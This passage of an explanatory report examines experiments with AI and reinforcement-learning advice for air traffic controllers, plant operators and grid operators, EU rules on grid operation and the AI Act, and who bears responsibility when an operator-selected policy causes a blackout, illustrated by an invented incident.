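The experienced controllers may have accepted suggestions deliberately, rather than because they had stopped thinking. The researchers had told everyone that each suggestion would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and accepting a safe but slightly awkward solution saves a busy professional effort. Westin and colleagues mention another possible motive from an earlier experiment, in which some students mostly agreed with a diagnostic aid that was wrong 20% of the time, perhaps to learn how reliable it was. None of the suggestions to the Swedish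 controllers was supposed to be unsafe, so the experiment could not show whether they would have caught one that was.

### Advice tuned by reinforcement learning

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a later experiment that included advice from a learned policy. The team recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and used data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of suggestions: some imitated the individual controller, some imitated the group, and some were meant to be optimal regardless of controllers' habits.

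Reinforcement learning produced the third kind indirectly. An RL agent adjusted the settings of a conventional avoidance algorithm, including the separation distance, to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. Controllers could accept the resulting heading, change it slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. In Sweden they could also reject the suggestion.

The agreement ratings varied a great deal between the two conflicts and the two countries:

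| Test | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised | Individual, group |
| Italy, second conflict | Depended on how much explanation came with the advice | |
| Sweden, first conflict | Individual, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Individual, group | Optimised |

One reason is that "optimised" did not mean the same thing in both countries. For the first conflict, which was identical in Italy and Sweden, the optimised suggestion was meant to keep the aircraft 6.6 nautical miles apart in Italy and 10.7 in Sweden, because the researchers had given the RL agent different options. A controller who accepts an "optimised" suggestion also accepts the engineers' settings, and may not know what they are.

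The individual suggestions were also partly guesswork, because most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. Six solutions per conflict from each controller were too few to train a reliable model, so the researchers inferred each person's style from the patterns they could see.

How controllers changed the suggestions is more informative than whether they accepted them. The researchers split the controllers in each country by how close their usual separation was to the optimised one. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the half whose habits were closer changed the suggested separation by a median of zero, and the other half by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. In Sweden the corresponding figures were 1.05 and 3.24. These controllers seem to have compared the advice with what they wanted and edited it accordingly, which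 looks much more like making a decision than confirming one. However, each group had only seven or nine people, and the difference was significant in only some conditions. The experiment also varied the style of the advice rather than its correctness, so it provides little evidence about whether controllers catch errors.

### A chemical plant run by students

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested RL advice in a simulated control room. Méndez and Thraves cite it as an example of RL supporting operators in a safety-critical setting. The 47 participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant and dealt with faults such as a failed nitrogen supply, which makes the pressure in a tank drop. One group had written procedures on the screen, and the other had the same procedures plus a box with AI suggestions.

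A model based on expert knowledge detected the fault, chose the relevant steps and worked out a range for any setting the participant had to adjust. An RL policy then proposed an exact value. If that value fell outside the range, the box displayed only the range.

The group with suggestions reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and followed the prescribed settings more accurately. The plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. The group with suggestions scored lower on *situational awareness*, or how well a person understands what is going on. When alarms piled up, it had trouble recovering the plant and following the recommended values precisely.

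These results need to be read with caution because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract reports higher situational awareness with the AI, while the results section reports lower. The results section also reports better overall performance in the group without AI, but the discussion says the group with AI performed better. The paper includes no significance tests for differences between the groups.

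The way Abbas and colleagues measured mistakes is a larger problem for the question of choice. They treated the policy's value as ideal and counted any departure from it as the participant's error, so a participant who rightly overruled a bad value would have scored worse than one who copied it. Participants who stayed closer to the suggestions recovered faster, as one would expect if the suggestions were good, but this doesn't show whether anyone was exercising judgement.

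Eye-tracking data show that some participants looked only at the AI's suggestions, some used only the written procedures, and others checked one against the other. In one comparison, a participant who cross-checked took longer to recover and had worse results than one who relied on the AI. But this compares only two people, in a test where the AI's advice was supposed to be right, so checking could only add time.

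Abbas and colleagues also trained a model on plant data and screen activity to predict when a participant was about to fail. They report 95.8% accuracy in the scenario with too many alarms. They propose that when the model predicts failure or overload, the software could offer to take over and wait for the operator to confirm. But an operator who is about to lose control is poorly placed to judge the offer, so confirming it would be weaker evidence of a real choice than almost any other confirmation.

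The researchers acknowledge that the participants were students with limited knowledge of process control. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a related study of a simulated formaldehyde plant, had 92 participants in four groups with different levels of support, but most of them were master's students.

### What makes a choice less real

Time is the most obvious limit on an operator's choice. An operator with 15 minutes has 36 seconds per plan to review 25 plans, but three minutes per plan to review five. A shorter list can therefore give the operator more of a choice, if the plans on it really differ. The controller and plant experiments offered one suggestion at a time, so they don't show how long the list should be.

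Highlighting and sorting also affect what people do. In *Designing Emergency Response Dispatch Systems for Better Dispatcher Performance*, McNab (2011) found that colour and position cues improved performance in a simulated emergency dispatch system, and that they helped more as time pressure and complexity increased. This is a good reason to highlight an overloaded line, but also to be careful about highlighting a recommended plan, because a misplaced highlight would probably do the most damage when the operator is busiest.

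A control room could easily measure the effect of list order. If software shows five equally presentable plans in random order, the plan an operator prefers should be at the top about 20% of the time. If the operator picks the top plan 60% of the time, position alone could explain about half of the choices, because an operator who takes the top plan automatically on half the days and chooses carefully on the rest would pick it 50% + 10% = 60% of the time. Shuffling the list every day would annoy operators, but a few weeks in a training simulator would be enough.

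A default plan is less of a concern if it is what would happen without the software, as with the normal topology in GridOptions, than if the software recommended it, because an operator who does nothing is then following the software's advice.

An operator also needs a practical way to depart from the system's suggestions. In the Italian controller experiment, the screen let controllers alter a suggestion but not reject it or turn the other aircraft instead. In GridOptions, an operator with a different idea has to test it in another system, so a plan from the list always has an advantage. With the Formula 1 tool, a strategist who distrusts the recommendation can at least see how much worse the tool rates the alternatives.

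A second person could help. On most of the German pilot lines, both a dispatcher and a signal setter consider each change. Railway Gazette International reports that in some areas one person does both jobs. The signalling system still blocks unsafe movements there, but nobody else can question whether the recommendation was a good idea.

### Remedies and how they did

Explanations are the most popular remedy. The Italian and Swedish experiment tested them with three displays. The simplest showed only the suggested heading as a line, the second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict, and the third also gave a written reason with the intended separation. Westin and colleagues expected better explanations to make controllers more positive about the advice, but they found no overall effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction.

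The researchers think a controller who can see the intended separation can also see that it's wrong for them. If so, the explanations failed to increase acceptance because they helped people disagree. This would be a success for human command, and the researchers now argue that explanations should aim for understanding instead of agreement. But controllers did not clearly rate their understanding of the advice higher when they got more explanation, so this remains an interpretation.

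The earlier Swedish experiment had a similar result. Trainees used two displays, one of which showed all the safe combinations of speed and heading at once. They said this display made the reasoning behind the suggestions much easier to understand, but they accepted suggestions equally often with either display.

Matching advice to an operator's style can make the operator more likely to accept it, but the advice might then repeat the operator's own mistakes. Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledge this risk and propose starting with advice that matches the operator's style, then gradually departing from that style as trust grows, so that the software becomes a kind of trainer. This could work well if operators know about it. If they don't, matching would be a way to gain their trust and then use it to change their decisions.

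Other researchers would move away from AI recommendations. Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025), in *The supportive AI framework*, argue that having to accept or reject them often overstrains people. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role*, from the AI4REALNET project, goes further, arguing that people are not suited to evaluating AI recommendations and taking responsibility for them, because the AI processes more data than they can and uses a model they don't understand.

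That argument is hard to answer if the operator gets one opaque recommendation and a minute to respond. It is weaker if the operator gets a day-ahead plan to read and simulate. The controllers who adjusted the separation show that professionals can evaluate advice about something they know well and can see on the screen.

Some evidence favours supporting people earlier in the decision. *Beyond Recommendations* tested software that continuously supported 32 professional pilots in a realistic setting as they worked towards a decision. This helped them think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. The researchers warn that this support can be disrupted. The pilots' comments suggest they wanted help gathering information quickly more than they wanted to be told what to do.

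Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating staff to protect their attention, training people to recognise fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying skills. These proposals are sensible, but each needs testing in a control room. For example, operators who have to enter a reason every time could soon start clicking through the box without thinking.

A more targeted version would hide the software's plans on one randomly chosen evening in ten until the operator has sketched a plan. This would prevent anchoring on those evenings and give the operator some practice. It would also record what the operator would have done alone, which is needed to tell whether the software changed the decision and whether the change was an improvement. It would not slow the operator down on the other nine evenings.

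### Choosing a policy is still untested

The AI4REALNET project is the most likely source of trials of RL with control-room staff. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios, 62 performance indicators and methods for assessing trust and workload, but reports no results from trials with operators. The project's publication list, in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, includes a study of the GridOptions tool with eight operators, but the tool uses conventional optimisation rather than RL.

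*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) reports that the project runs until March 2027 and planned to bring its software components together at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026. The components include several RL agents, software that predicts when an agent will fail, and a screen where operators can adopt suggestions. A warning that the agent is likely to fail could reduce complacency by telling operators when to pay attention. It would need the same test as any other advice, since operators might relax when there is no warning.

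No published study appears to have measured operators choosing among trained RL policies. The controllers responded to single changes of course, the students responded to single control settings, and the GridOptions operators worked with plans. In the grid experiment by Lautenbacher and colleagues, an algorithm picked the policy. The satellite researchers left studies with operators to future work.

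Results for single actions may not carry over to policies. A controller can see where an aircraft will go after a turn, but a fault in a policy may not appear until the wind changes days later. An experiment would have to cover both the selection and what happens next. Researchers could give operators three policies with similar average scores, one of which handles strong wind badly, and a forecast of a windy week. Some operators would see only the scores, and others could run each policy on days they chose. The selected policy would then run in the simulator, and the researchers would record whether operators noticed trouble and how long they took to stop it. If eight operators each faced five flawed policies, there would be 40 chances to catch one, enough to distinguish a group that catches most from a group that catches few.

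## Who answers for the chosen policy

Suppose an operator on a real power grid selects a policy with a hidden flaw, nobody notices in time, and a town loses power. Several people will ask who is responsible. The regulator will want an explanation, a shopkeeper whose frozen food spoiled will want compensation, and the operator's colleagues will want to know whether the operator did anything wrong.

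The regulator is asking about *accountability*. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes this as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The shopkeeper is asking about *legal liability*, a duty to pay compensation or a penalty. The law can impose this duty on someone who did nothing wrong, such as the maker of a product with an undetected defect. The colleagues are asking about *moral responsibility*, which is whether a person deserves blame. An operator may have to explain a blackout to an inquiry without owing money or deserving blame.

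### Knowledge, control, time and authority

A company can make an operator accountable by putting the operator's name on a form, but that isn't enough to make the operator blameworthy. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for blame: the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing, and they had control over it. In a control room, the operator also needs enough time to use that knowledge and control, and the authority to refuse.

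Each condition is a matter of degree. An operator needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact chain of events, and one who ignored a simulation of the overload on the next screen can't claim ignorance. Control requires that a different decision would have changed the outcome. If every policy on the list would have blacked out the town, picking another would have made no difference, though rejecting them all might have. An operator can also have formal authority to reject the software's candidates but little freedom to use it. If a company demands a written justification for every rejection but never for an acceptance, its staff will soon learn that it expects them to accept.

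Marot and colleagues at the French grid operator RTE want designers to make it clear who is in charge and to make sure operators understand the assistant well enough to explain decisions themselves. A neural policy makes the second requirement hard to meet, because "the policy chose it" is true but doesn't explain the decision.

### What grid companies must already do

Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, which contains the main EU rules for running a high-voltage grid, is older than these tools. It places its duties on the *transmission system operator*, which is the grid company rather than the person at the desk. The company must simulate the failures on its list, check whether the grid would stay within its limits after each one, and prepare and carry out remedies where it would not. The remedies in the regulation include changing the topology. The company must choose remedies that are effective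 and economically efficient, and consider the risk that a topology change will itself cause a fault. It must also train and certify its control-room staff.

These duties are the same whether a person, an optimiser or a neural network proposes the remedy. A company that lets a policy switch lines overnight still has to follow the N-1 rule, and it can't satisfy a regulator by blaming the software. But the regulation relaxes the rule during switching and while the company prepares and activates remedies, so a short breach of N-1 after a line fails doesn't necessarily break the law.

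If a remedy affects a neighbouring grid, the two grid companies must assess its effects together. This is awkward when an operator selects a policy, because the companies can discuss a plan the day before but not actions that nobody has seen. They would probably have to agree in advance which substations the policy may switch.

### When a tool counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which in electricity supply are AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*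 (2026), excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A tool that uses conventional optimisation may still fall under the Act. The same amendments added a list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify systems, and the list includes systems based on search and optimisation.

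The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so the Commission excludes tools that merely inform, support or optimise. It also counts a system only if a member state has designated the company using it as critical. Companies need not tell their suppliers about this status, so it is hard for outsiders to know where the rules apply.

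The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples for electricity grids:

| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage so that operators can switch loads | No | It only adds to the operators' options, and a false alarm causes no outage |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | There is no direct link to harm, although errors can affect grid stability |
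| Detects unusual data so that an operator can check it | No | It enriches the operator's decision |
| Detects unusual data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |

The last two examples are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks unusual grid data is often deciding about grid stability. The reason for excluding the warning system is also incomplete, because a missed alarm could do harm even if a false alarm does not.

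By these examples, a tool like GridOptions would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because it gives operators more options and does not act by itself. The case for excluding it is weaker than for a warning system, though, because a bad plan can cause an outage if an operator accepts it. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that, under the draft, human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

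A policy that switches substations without approval is more likely to count. Even then, a grid company could argue that the policy optimises flows while separate protection equipment disconnects overloaded lines. The draft guidelines treat such a backup as relevant. But protection equipment saves a line by disconnecting it, and if that blacks out a hospital, the policy's failure has endangered people's health.

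The draft dates from May 2026, before the new definition became law. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the final guidelines should appear by the end of 2026. The electricity industry association Eurelectric (2025) asked the Commission to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms", and the draft largely does so. As a result, the AI Act's rules on human oversight may not cover the tools that leave most of the decision to a human.

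### The oversight rules and their dates

For systems that do count, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the *provider*, usually the developer, to make effective human oversight possible. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The last requirement needs care on a grid, because stopping a policy halfway through its response to a line failure could leave the grid in a worse state than letting it finish.

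Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These requirements come close to the conditions for fair blame, but the article does not mention time. A company could train its operators and give them the power to refuse, but allow them only two minutes to do so.

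Eurelectric asked whether a company that uses its own system becomes both provider and deployer. Under the Act's definitions, a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. TenneT would therefore have the duties of both a provider and a deployer if GridOptions were high-risk.

The 2026 amendments left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed their start date from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already in service by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether retraining a policy with a new reward would count as a significant change.

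For now, a grid company's main duty to its operators under the Act is to support their *AI literacy*, but the amendments specify that the company need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

AI in rail systems can be high-risk, but most of the Act doesn't apply to it directly. The EU plans to write similar requirements into its railway legislation instead.

### Who pays

The AI Act imposes duties to prevent harm but has no rules on compensation. The Florence School of Regulation explains that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. The EU instead revised its rules on defective products, which explicitly cover software and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable under these rules without being at fault.

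They do not cover damage to the grid itself, such as a transformer that burns out because AI software malfunctioned. The grid company would have to claim under national law, which differs between countries. If the company wrote the software itself, there may be no one to claim from.

Operators are unlikely to pay much themselves, because in many countries the employer pays for damage that an employee causes through an ordinary mistake at work. But operators can still lose their certificate, job or reputation, and the public may remember their names long after the company's insurer has settled the claims.

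### Does a learned policy leave a gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We usually hold a machine's maker or user responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine learns its own rules from experience, the maker no longer writes them and the user can't foresee them. Matthias concluded that nobody can be held responsible in such cases, because it would be unfair to blame either the maker or the user.

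Reinforcement learning fits this description well, since engineers write the reward and training produces the policy. But Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. In the systems discussed here, training normally ends before the operator chooses a policy, so engineers can test the same network that will later run.

People can also be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict the outcome. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they couldn't know which child it would bite. A grid company that runs a policy it can't fully predict has likewise decided to take a risk. This reply is convincing if the company could have estimated the risk, but less so for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed, where a small gap in responsibility may remain.

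Other philosophers see less of a problem. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people and machines often act together, with people supervising, so responsibility lies with whoever sets the goals and can stop the machine. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, because our ordinary ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases.

That flexibility can hurt whoever is closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human in an automated system may take the blame and protect the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, people blamed the operators or pilots for mistakes that confusing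 instruments and automation had helped cause.

Selecting a policy could make this worse. If an operator chose a particular policy at 21:14, an investigator has a clear human decision to point to, whereas the team that wrote the reward formula may have broken up three years earlier.

Still, operators sometimes choose carelessly, and they would have less reason to look closely if they were never blamed. European aviation law has a compromise called *just culture*. Staff are not punished for actions or omissions that fit their experience and training, but they can be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Control rooms could apply the same rule to operators' choices of policy.

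In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two requirements for *meaningful human control*. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

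These conditions are more useful for policies than a rule that someone must approve each action. Suppose an operator cares whether a hospital depends on a single line, but the reward is based only on line loads. The policy will then ignore the hospital's dependence on that line, and tracking fails even if the operator monitors the system constantly. Tracing fails if the engineers understand the network and the operators understand the grid, but nobody understands how the two fit together. Both conditions are weakened by the lack of a threshold, so a company could always find someone who understands the policy to some extent.

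In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Requiring it anyway makes a flawed tool look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the institution to its frontline staff. Green would require the institution to justify using the tool at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on that oversight.

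Grid operators can simulate a plan, and they see its effects within hours, while the officials Green had in mind may see a single risk score for a defendant and never learn whether it was right. But these advantages mostly support letting operators approve plans. Choosing among trained policies is still untested, so a company that followed Green's standard could not yet count that choice as a safeguard.

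### Command without control

Detailed control may be the wrong thing to ask for, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for military robots in *Meaningful Human Command*. They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is the narrower job of seeing that orders are carried out. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. As robots become more capable, the human role shifts towards command.

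Hepworth and colleagues take *mission command*, which goes back to the Prussian army, as their model. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The terms are still in dispute. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has also dropped "meaningful human control", but its replacement, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", keeps the word "control", which Hepworth and colleagues want to move away from.

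An operator who selects a policy does something similar, expressing the purpose through the choice of trade-off and the acceptable risk through the safety limits. But mission command also requires mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem, and subordinates who take the initiative when circumstances change. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of these principles.

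A lieutenant who realises that an order would defeat its own purpose can question it or depart from it, and may later have to answer to a court martial. A policy does what its training has made likely, and disciplining it afterwards would be pointless. A commander who delegates to a lieutenant shares responsibility with that lieutenant, but an operator who delegates to a policy shares it only with the people who built, tested and bought the policy. "Command" therefore describes the operator's role well, but the comparison is a poor reason to accept less control. The case for the concept so far consists of arguments and a fictional scenario, and no trial has shown that commanders would understand their machines well enough.

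### A substation splits at 02:41

An invented incident shows how responsibility might be divided. An operator can choose one of three trained policies to run part of a grid overnight: a cautious one that rarely switches, a balanced one, and one that keeps line loads as low as possible. The forecast is mild, so the operator picks the balanced policy at 21:14.

At 02:40 lightning disconnects a line, and the load on another rises to 108%. A minute later the policy splits a substation in a way nobody has seen it do before. The split brings the heaviest load down to 97%, and the shield allows it because no line would exceed 98% at the next step. But a town and some nearby wind farms are now connected to the rest of the grid by a single line. At 03:05 the wind picks up, the farms' output overloads that line, and its protection disconnects it. Thirty thousand people lose power for 40 minutes.

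| Who | Questions | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Designers of the rewards | Did the reward discourage leaving customers on a single line? If not, whom did the designers tell? | Reward formula, design notes |
| Team that approved the candidates | Did the tests include this line failure in strong wind? Why did the shield ignore the next possible failure? | Test results, shield settings |
| Employer | Why did the company use a policy instead of a plan? What else did the operator have to do that night? Could the operator have refused all three policies? | Staff rotas, instructions, earlier refusals |
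| Operator | Did the operator know anything that pointed to a different choice? What did the operator do between 02:41 and 03:05? | Decision record, alarms, phone logs |

The designers may have a lot to explain. The line-loading reward that Lautenbacher and colleagues used depends only on the flows at that moment, so this split would increase the reward regardless of what would happen if one more line failed. The designers have a better defence if they knew this and warned the approval team than if they left others to discover it.

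Suppose the grid has 200 lines and ten equally common types of weather, and the approval team tested the policy on 1,000 random simulated nights with one random line failure each. Any particular combination of line and weather comes up on average once in 2,000 nights, so there is about a 61% chance that the tests never included it. Testing every combination once would have taken 2,000 nights, and an inquiry could reasonably ask why a team that had time to simulate 1,000 did not do that.

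The operator's share of the blame depends on the timing and on what the screen showed. The split happened a minute after the line failed, when the operator was probably on the phone to a repair crew, but the operator then had 24 minutes to undo it. If the screen clearly warned that the town depended on one line, the operator should have reacted. If the split was just one entry among 60 alarms, the fault lies more with whoever designed the display and with the company that accepted it.

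Engineers can also replay the night with the other two policies. If both would have split the same substation, the operator's choice made no difference. If the cautious policy would have used redispatch instead, the choice contributed to the blackout, but that doesn't justify blame, because nothing at 21:14 suggested that the balanced policy would do worse. Marot and colleagues list *outcome bias*, judging a decision by its result instead of how it was made, among the biases that affect operators. Investigators are prone to it too, and could guard against it by asking a few other operators to choose from the same evening's screen before telling them what happened.

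If the operator had instead approved a fixed plan that evening, nothing would have happened at 02:41 until the operator acted, because a plan for an ordinary night contains no response to a lightning strike. If the operator had then tried the same split in the simulator, seen that it left the town on a single line and gone ahead anyway, the blackout would have been much more clearly the operator's responsibility. If the split had been a scheduled step in the plan, the operator could have read it at nine in the evening, and the usual N-1 check should have flagged it. The operator bears more responsibility for a plan, but also has the knowledge and time to meet it. More of the responsibility for a policy falls on the people who trained and tested it.

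A company can narrow the difference by having software simulate each of the 200 possible line failures under the selected policy before the night begins and record the policy's first response. The operator would read only the responses that leave customers on one line or move a load close to its limit. The simulations wouldn't show what the policy does after a second failure or a change in the wind, but they could have shown the operator the 02:41 split at nine in the evening. An operator who saw that warning and ignored it would bear far more responsibility for the split.

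### What to write down

Most of these questions are impossible to answer if the only record is a list of switching actions. A useful record also describes the choice:

| Item | Entry for the night in the example |
|---|---|
| Options shown | Cautious, balanced and low-loading policies, in that order, with the scores on the screen |
| Options withheld | A fourth policy, removed because its average scores were close to those of the balanced one |
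| Forecast | Issued at 20:30, mild wind all night |
| Software version | Exact versions of the policy, simulator and shield; shield limit 98%, one step ahead |
| Priorities | The weights behind each policy, who set them and when |
| Choice | Balanced policy, for 22:00 to 06:00, selected at 21:14 |
| Reason | "Mild forecast, no maintenance tonight" |
| Later overrides | None by the shield; the operator stopped the policy at 03:07 |

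The withheld options matter because an operator can't be at fault for failing to choose a policy the software never showed. Here the fourth policy might have behaved quite differently from the balanced one despite its similar scores. Software that discards thousands of plans can store only the candidates it dropped in the last round, and keep its inputs and selection rules so that engineers can regenerate the full list.

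Engineers also need to be able to replay the policy's decisions. If the policy picks its actions partly at random, the record must include the random numbers it used, or a replay may produce different actions. The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for a policy that stays in service for years. It would be safer to keep the record until the policy has been retired and the deadline for legal claims has passed.

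The operator's reason is the hardest item to record well, because people who must fill in a box every night soon treat it as a formality. The software could ask for a reason only when the operator departs from their usual choice, and on a few random nights for comparison. Operators also need to know who will read their answers. If managers use the record to discipline people who decide quickly, operators will leave the screen open for ten minutes before they click, and the record will make it look as if they reviewed the policies carefully when they didn't.

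A record like this could also make the operator easier to blame, since it describes one person's decision in great detail. It should therefore name the people who approved the reward, the tests and the shield's settings, with the date and reasons for each approval, so that the operator's name isn't the only one an investigator finds.
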